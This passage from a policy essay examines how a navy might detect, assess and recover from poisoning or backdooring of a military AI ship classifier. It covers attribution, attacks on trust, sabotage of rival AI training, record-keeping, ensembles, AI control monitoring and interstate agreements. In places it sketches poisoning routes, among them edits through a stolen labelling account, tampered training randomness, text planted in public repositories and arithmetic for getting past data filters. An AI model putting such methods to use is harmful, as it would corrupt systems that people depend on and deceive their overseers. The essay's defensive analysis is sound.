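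None of these reports mentions tampering. The episode is closest to what CSET called inadvertent escalation, in which people misapply a system and decision-makers get bad information as a result. It is evidence that a wrong AI output seen by one analyst can go on to affect an armed operation, which the 2023 brief could only forecast. But it isn't evidence that discovering a compromise pushes leaders to attack, because the officials stopped when they found out that the report was wrong.

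A poisoned model could have produced the same report. An enemy might not need to alter the training data, because the chatbot was reading public information that anyone might forge. Homeland Security News Wire cites the ship as an example of the risk of combining military data with commercial and open sources. The check that worked here would also have worked against poisoning if the officials compared the report with evidence that the enemy had not altered.

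### Telling an attack from a malfunction

After an error like that, somebody has to decide whether an enemy caused it. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND's European arm for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, raises this among other concerns. It covers attacks on AI in armed forces and critical national infrastructure.

The project summarised in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* analysed five scenarios, chosen to illustrate the breadth of what could happen. The scenarios can show how an attack might lead to a crisis, but not how likely that is. According to the summary, models fail often enough without interference that a state may struggle to tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack. If it concludes that someone attacked, it may not know who. The researchers expect this uncertainty to create openings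 for miscalculation and mistrust. As the tools for attacking AI spread, non-state groups will be able to use them too, which will make the attacker even harder to identify.

The ship case has this problem because the log shows that the contractor's account was used but not who used it. If a rival's fleet is approaching, leaders will probably suspect the rival first, whatever they can prove from the log.

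RAND also found that an ally or an enemy may react to a vulnerability it believes exists, even if it doesn't. Perceived weakness in a country's AI can make its defence less credible. That gives the navy a reason to keep the tampering secret from everyone, including allied navies that may have trained their own models on the same images.

Discovering tampering would have the gravest consequences if it involved nuclear forces. Some communications systems carry both conventional and nuclear orders, so an attack on the conventional side could accidentally reach the nuclear side. A state that found tampering in such a system would have to consider the possibility that someone was preparing to disable its nuclear forces, even if the intruder wanted only to blind a few patrol ships. Wehsener and colleagues note that Russian doctrine treats any attack on Russia's nuclear command as a possible justification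 for using nuclear weapons.

### Attacks on trust

An attacker may want the tampering to be found. Hoffman observed that attackers do not need to break a defence if they can destroy the defender's confidence in it, and used the VirusTotal allegation to illustrate this.

In the ship case, such an attacker would log in with the contractor's password, change the crop on 2,000 images and leave the log untouched. The changes have no effect on the model, but the engineers find them and estimate a 30% chance of a backdoor. Because 30% is above her threshold, the commander correctly switches to the fallback, giving up a sound model. This kind of attack avoids the problem that makes poisoning unreliable, because it works through the victim's reaction and doesn't need the training run to produce a working backdoor.

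Making a false claim of tampering takes even less effort. Suppose the navy has found nothing wrong and puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, and a rival then announces that it has poisoned the ship model. The announcement should raise the estimate above 10% only if a rival with a real backdoor would be more than five times as likely to make it as a rival without one. But a rival without a backdoor seems more likely to make it, because a rival with a working one has a strong reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would send the navy straight to its backups.

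A rival's claim to have tampered with the model should therefore change the commander's mind very little if it comes without evidence. The claim is harder to dismiss if the rival publishes a few genuine images from the training set, because they prove that someone had access to it. They don't prove that anyone altered the data, or that an alteration changed the model. But a minister who sees navy photographs on a rival's website may act before anyone explains this.

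The opportunity for such attacks grows as militaries rely more on AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what AI systems can do for the military, and names compromise by adversaries as one of two causes. (The other is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend.)

### Sabotaging a rival's training on purpose

Some strategists see a use for tampering in peacetime. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, great powers could deter one another from seizing a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that came close. The sabotage would range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither side dared to use nuclear weapons first.

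AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* divides the proposal into three claims. The first is that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, and that a monopoly on it would probably bring geopolitical dominance. The second is that major powers understand this and watch each other closely. The third is that a state will sabotage a rival that it sees making significant progress. The article's objection, as its title suggests, is that states may not be able to see a rival's progress well enough.

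IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives points for and against the proposal. One point in favour is that progress may be slow enough for China to notice and respond to an American lead. However, influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and even accurate spying on today's projects might not reveal what they will lead to.

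Poisoning a training run is a poor way to send a threat because covert tampering depends on going unnoticed, while deterrence works only if the other side knows what will happen to it and why. The proposal itself calls for clearly communicated steps of escalation. A laboratory whose training run goes wrong may blame its own engineers or a faulty machine, as engineers at ByteDance might have done. It would then repair the fault and carry on undeterred.

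If the laboratory discovers the sabotage, it can't tell the purpose from the altered data, because the same model might run a chatbot and be used by an air force. Its government would have to decide whether a rival was enforcing a limit on AI development or preparing for war, and would face all the same doubts about timing and worst cases.

The effects of the sabotage could also spread beyond its target. Homeland Security News Wire warns that a military that poisons an opponent's data to fool a targeting system may unintentionally cause economic losses and civilian harm, and possibly escalation. Hoffman adds that anyone who finds a planted flaw can exploit it. If one state weakened the defences of a rival's power grid so that it could attack later, a third party could use the weakness first, and the rival would probably blame the state that planted it.

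## What preparation shortens the assessment or reduces reliance on it?

In the timetable for the ship case, the engineers spend the first 24 hours finding out which images changed and when, and later need 20 hours to test a retrained model. A navy that had kept the right records could trace the changes in a few hours. Testing is harder to speed up, so the navy also has to prepare for having no answer in time.

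### Records and copies worth keeping

Hashing the files takes the fewest resources of any preparation. If the navy's 200,000 images take up 2 megabytes each, a computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can hash them all in about 13 minutes, and the list of hashes fits in a few megabytes. Even without a backup, comparing an old list with a new one shows which files changed, though not what they looked like before. The list has to be stored where the labelling accounts can't change it, or an intruder could replace the hashes along with the images.

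A hash doesn't show who made a change, so NSA and its partners want every revision to carry the digital signature of the person who made it. They also want the database's certificate checked whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, engineers should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. In the ship case the check would probably have passed, because someone used the contractor's account, and if the labelling tool signs for whoever has logged in, each false label has a valid signature. The signatures would still help afterwards, because the engineers could list everything signed with that account's key.

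Requiring a second person to approve changes to a dataset, as IAPS recommends, might have stopped the tampering. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need about 14 working weeks to check all 200,000 labels. Checking only changes to already approved labels would be much faster, and 2,000 changes would take under six hours.

Hashing and signing work badly for pictures from the open web, because nobody holds an original to compare them with. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That could work for pictures of container ships, but few websites show a rival's submarine tenders.

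Logs establish the period under suspicion if nobody can rewrite them and they go back far enough. If each edit takes a kilobyte, ten million edits fit into 10 gigabytes, so a navy has little reason to overwrite its logs after a few weeks. IAPS suggests storage in which data can be written once and never changed. But a log misses any change made outside the tool that keeps it. The engineers should also log each training run, including its code and random numbers. The attack catalogue that Vassilev and colleagues compiled for NIST (2025) describes an attacker who makes a model worse at chosen classes by manipulating the randomness in training, which leaves no altered image to find.

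Storing checkpoints can cost a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many the navy keeps. The fullest record that IAPS describes includes the weights, the training batch and other details at every training step, which it expects to create major storage bottlenecks. For a ship model with 10 million weights trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 4 terabytes, which a navy could afford. For a language model with 70 billion weights, they would fill about 14 petabytes. Rollback needs far less storage, because checkpoints from within a tainted run are mostly useless. Keeping one finished model from each monthly version of the dataset would take half a gigabyte a year for the ship model and under 2 terabytes for the language model. Each copy needs a signed record of its training data and test results, and it is useful only if the tampering began after the engineers made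 it.

Training five clean ship models as references, enough to measure how often sound models disagree, would take 50 machine-hours at ten hours each. Repeating this every month would occupy one machine for 25 days a year. However, reference models trained on data the intruder had already altered would make the suspect model look normal.

Building an independent test set mostly takes people's time. Two people who each label 10,000 pictures at 30 seconds apiece would need about 170 hours in total. They should not work for the contractor that labels the training data. The set goes out of date as new ships appear, and it can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from its pictures.

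Suppose good records cut the first 24 hours to 6, and a clean training machine with the backup already loaded cuts another 6 hours to 1. If the other steps take as long as before, the options become available at these times:

| Response | Ready without preparation | Ready with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| February model | Hour 24 | Hour 14 |
| Retraining after the records are complete | Hour 66 | Hour 43 |
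| Retraining started at once | Hour 42 | Hour 37 |

These durations are invented. If the engineers start training at once, as in the last row, preparation saves only five hours, because testing takes up more than half of the remaining time. Good records then help mainly by letting the engineers learn by hour 6 whether the backup is clean, before they have wasted a training run on it.

### Fallbacks that don't share the model's faults

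RAND's 2026 study for the UK government recommends recovery plans and fallback options for military AI, nuclear command and critical infrastructure. A fallback protects the commander only if the tampering couldn't have reached it. An older radar program qualifies if engineers tuned it years ago on other data and haven't since used the suspect ship model's output to update it.

People are the most independent fallback, but they lose the skill if they always use the model. If the analysts work without it one day in thirty, the navy gives up about 3% of the model's benefit and learns how many cameras they can watch unaided. This practice also reduces the harm from false alarms, including those that a rival causes on purpose.

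### Do different models fail independently?

Running several different models and comparing their answers can also reduce reliance on the assessment. NSA and its partners recommend such ensembles because poisoned data may affect only some of the models, leaving the majority accurate. IAPS suggests that governments buy from several developers and let staff use one company's AI to check another's.

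Suppose two ship models share a base model. Let s be the chance that someone tampered with the base, and q the chance that someone tampered separately with each model's own fine-tuning data. If tampering with the base always reaches both models, the chance that both are bad is:

s + (1 − s) × q²

With s and q both at 5%, each model has a 9.75% chance of being bad. The formula gives a 5.2% chance that both are bad, compared with less than 1% if they failed independently. A third model on the same base lowers the chance that all are bad only to 5.0%, and adding more such models can't bring it below 5%.

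The real figure may be lower, since tampering with a base model doesn't always survive clean fine-tuning. The navy could measure the overlap for its own models by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the base model, building both models from it in the usual way, and counting how often both respond to its trigger.

Models with different bases can still fail together if they learned from the same data. Two networks of quite different design would both learn from 300 tenders labelled as tankers if they were trained on the navy's 200,000 images. Buying from two companies doesn't rule this out, because both may have copied the same web pages or hired the same labelling firm. IAPS reports that a security researcher planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories, which other developers could also have collected.

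Engineers can train partly independent models by dividing the training set into separate parts and using one for each model, so that an altered example reaches only one of them. NIST lists defences of this kind. If the navy split its images at random into five parts, however, each part would receive about 400 of the 2,000 altered ones, and all five models could learn the same backdoor. Splitting by labelling firm would be better, because a stolen password at one firm would then affect only one model, which the other four could outvote. Each model would learn from fewer images and probably be less accurate, and the split would not protect against tampering through an account that could edit all the data.

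### Limits on what the model may do

CSET's 2023 brief recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and leaving others, such as what an adversary intends, to people. It also suggests keeping AI out of some areas altogether. The navy might use the model to sort ships by type but never to judge whether a convoy is preparing to attack.

IAPS extends this idea to models that may already be compromised. In the approach it calls *AI control*, operators monitor a model in service and block harmful behaviour without first proving the model sound. They log what the model does, restrict it to defined tasks, run it in an isolated environment and, for language models, read its intermediate reasoning.

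This suits an AI agent better than a ship classifier. If a compromised agent tries to run an attacker's program, a monitor can stop it. A compromised classifier does harm by failing to report a ship, which leaves a monitor nothing to block. The navy could have an analyst recheck a random sample of the pictures in which the classifier flagged nothing. Suppose there are 5,000 such pictures a day and the analyst has time for 100. If a tender appears in one of them, the analyst has a 2% chance of seeing it. If it appears in 20, the chance rises to about a third.

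### Agreeing when to withdraw the model

In peacetime, the commander's staff can estimate how good the fallback is and how much harm a missed ship would do, since her threshold for using a suspect model depends on both. They can also settle who may order the model's withdrawal, how long the switch should take and what has to happen before the model returns. For example, a rule could require the navy to switch to the fallback within four hours of confirming any unexplained change to the model's training data, and to go back only to a model trained on data from before the change.

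Such a rule spares staff from arguing about probabilities during a crisis. But an enemy who learns of it can force a withdrawal by cropping a few pictures, so the navy should keep the details secret. It should also let the commander override the rule when the fallback is inadequate.

Senior decision-makers have to understand what they are overriding, so CSET recommends that they take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on, and learn how those systems fail. This takes up their time, and the training has to be repeated when people change posts.

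### What guidance and research programmes cover

Most published guidance is about keeping attackers out. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, encouraged defence contractors, among others, to review guidance the agency had written with NSA and other partners. That guidance says to abort training and audit the database, which is the closest it comes to a procedure for what to do after tampering is discovered. It lists incident response planning as a concern for models in service but doesn't explain how to find out what a tampered model learned.

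Some of its preventive advice also looks weaker than it did in May 2025. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results, published that October, suggest that this does little good. The agencies also advise buyers to ask for a certificate that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign one even if the model had an undiscovered backdoor.

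NIST's catalogue covers more of what follows a discovery. It describes tracing a detected attack to its source in the training set, and repairing a backdoored model by pruning, retraining or fine-tuning it. But it is a survey of methods and doesn't set an order of work or time limits. It warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

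The US defence rules of 2026 have a similar gap. The Department of War's cyber-testing manual includes an optional hunt for earlier intrusions, which might find the stranger using the contractor's password but wouldn't show what the ship model had learned from the altered pictures.

The *AI Integrity* paper from IAPS combines prevention with some help afterwards. It sets out four approaches:

- *Infrastructure security* protects the weights, the data and the programs that filter the data. After a discovery, its logs and hashes narrow the search.
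- *Data auditing* filters out poisoned material, records where data came from and traces bad behaviour back to training examples.
- *Model auditing* tests the model's behaviour and examines its weights, ideally at every checkpoint, which would help to show when a change appeared.
- *AI control* limits the harm a compromised model can do in service.

IAPS considers all four significantly underdeveloped. It gives an example of why filtering alone is not enough. If 287,000 poisoned tokens, about the amount in 250 documents, are enough to plant a backdoor, and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

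The paper deliberately covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so the security standards it proposes would not apply to a ship classifier. Its proposed centre, where AI developers, data-centre operators and US security agencies would share reports of attacks, would be more useful once tampering is found. If the same contractor labelled pictures for two navies, a warning from one could spare the other weeks of uncertainty. IAPS thinks companies would need legal protection to share such reports, because competition law may not clearly allow it.

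*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay by Miyazono published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a $250 million pilot programme run by a new AI Security Office under the defence and commerce departments. One set of teams would try to poison training data and break into AI companies, while another would try to detect and stop them. The office would commit $185 million to the teams and to secure computing by day 60. An exercise would follow on day 150, and the attackers would demonstrate poisoning on released models by day 180.

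Miyazono argues that IARPA's TrojAI programme addressed the right problem on too small a scale. His claim that there are no known strategies for detecting or mitigating such attacks is too strong, since TrojAI's contests and Microsoft's scanner both found some backdoors. The tasks listed for the pilot also cover only detection and prevention. An exercise closer to the navy's problem would give the defenders a model, tell them only that someone had altered part of its data, and count the hours until they could say what had changed. This would measure how long an assessment takes, which anyone writing a withdrawal rule now has to guess.

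### Agreements between states

States can also try to make tampering rarer, or a discovery less dangerous. CSET proposed that the United States explain the safeguards on its decision-support systems, develop technical safeguards with other countries, and commit to restraint in operations that target AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. It also proposed encouraging China to take similar precautions. RAND recommends clear red lines and response options, channels for talking to adversaries, and information sharing with allies about attacks. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests starting with voluntary steps, such as advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems and agreed procedures for communicating about AI incidents.

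A channel to the rival would let the navy's government ask about the altered images. A denial would be weak evidence, because a guilty state would deny it too. The question would also reveal that the navy had found the tampering, so the government should ask only after the commander has switched to the fallback. The channel could still help the government explain that the extra patrols at sea were replacing a withdrawn model and were not the start of an attack.

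A promise not to tamper is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Usually only the victim can notice a breach, and it must then work out who was responsible. Suppose victims discover 20% of tampering operations and correctly identify the culprit in half of those cases. A state that broke its promise once would have a 10% chance of exposure, and one that broke it ten times would have a 65% chance if the operations were independent. On these invented numbers, victims could expose a sustained campaign but probably not a single backdoor saved for a war.

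The records that shorten an assessment would also help a victim tell spying from tampering, which states would need to do if they tolerate some spying but forbid tampering. If a rival's spies entered the navy's server and every hash still matched the protected list, the navy could show that they hadn't altered the images, though not that they hadn't copied the model. Without good records, the navy couldn't tell whether the spies had tampered with the images or only read them.

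The states would also have to agree on which systems are off limits. Nuclear warning systems are an obvious candidate, but some networks carry both conventional and nuclear messages, and a state that listed them all would give its rival a set of targets. The incentives also work against restraint. Homeland Security News Wire expects AI decision-support systems, and the data centres, undersea cables and data they depend on, to become more attractive targets as militaries find the systems more useful.

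States may refrain from some tampering even without verification. A state might leave a rival's warning systems alone because it fears that the rival would see an intrusion as the first move of a war. A government can strengthen that fear by stating in advance how it would treat such an intrusion if it found one, as RAND's red lines would require. It can also show rivals that its ships operate well without machine-learning models, so that rivals have less to gain from tampering.
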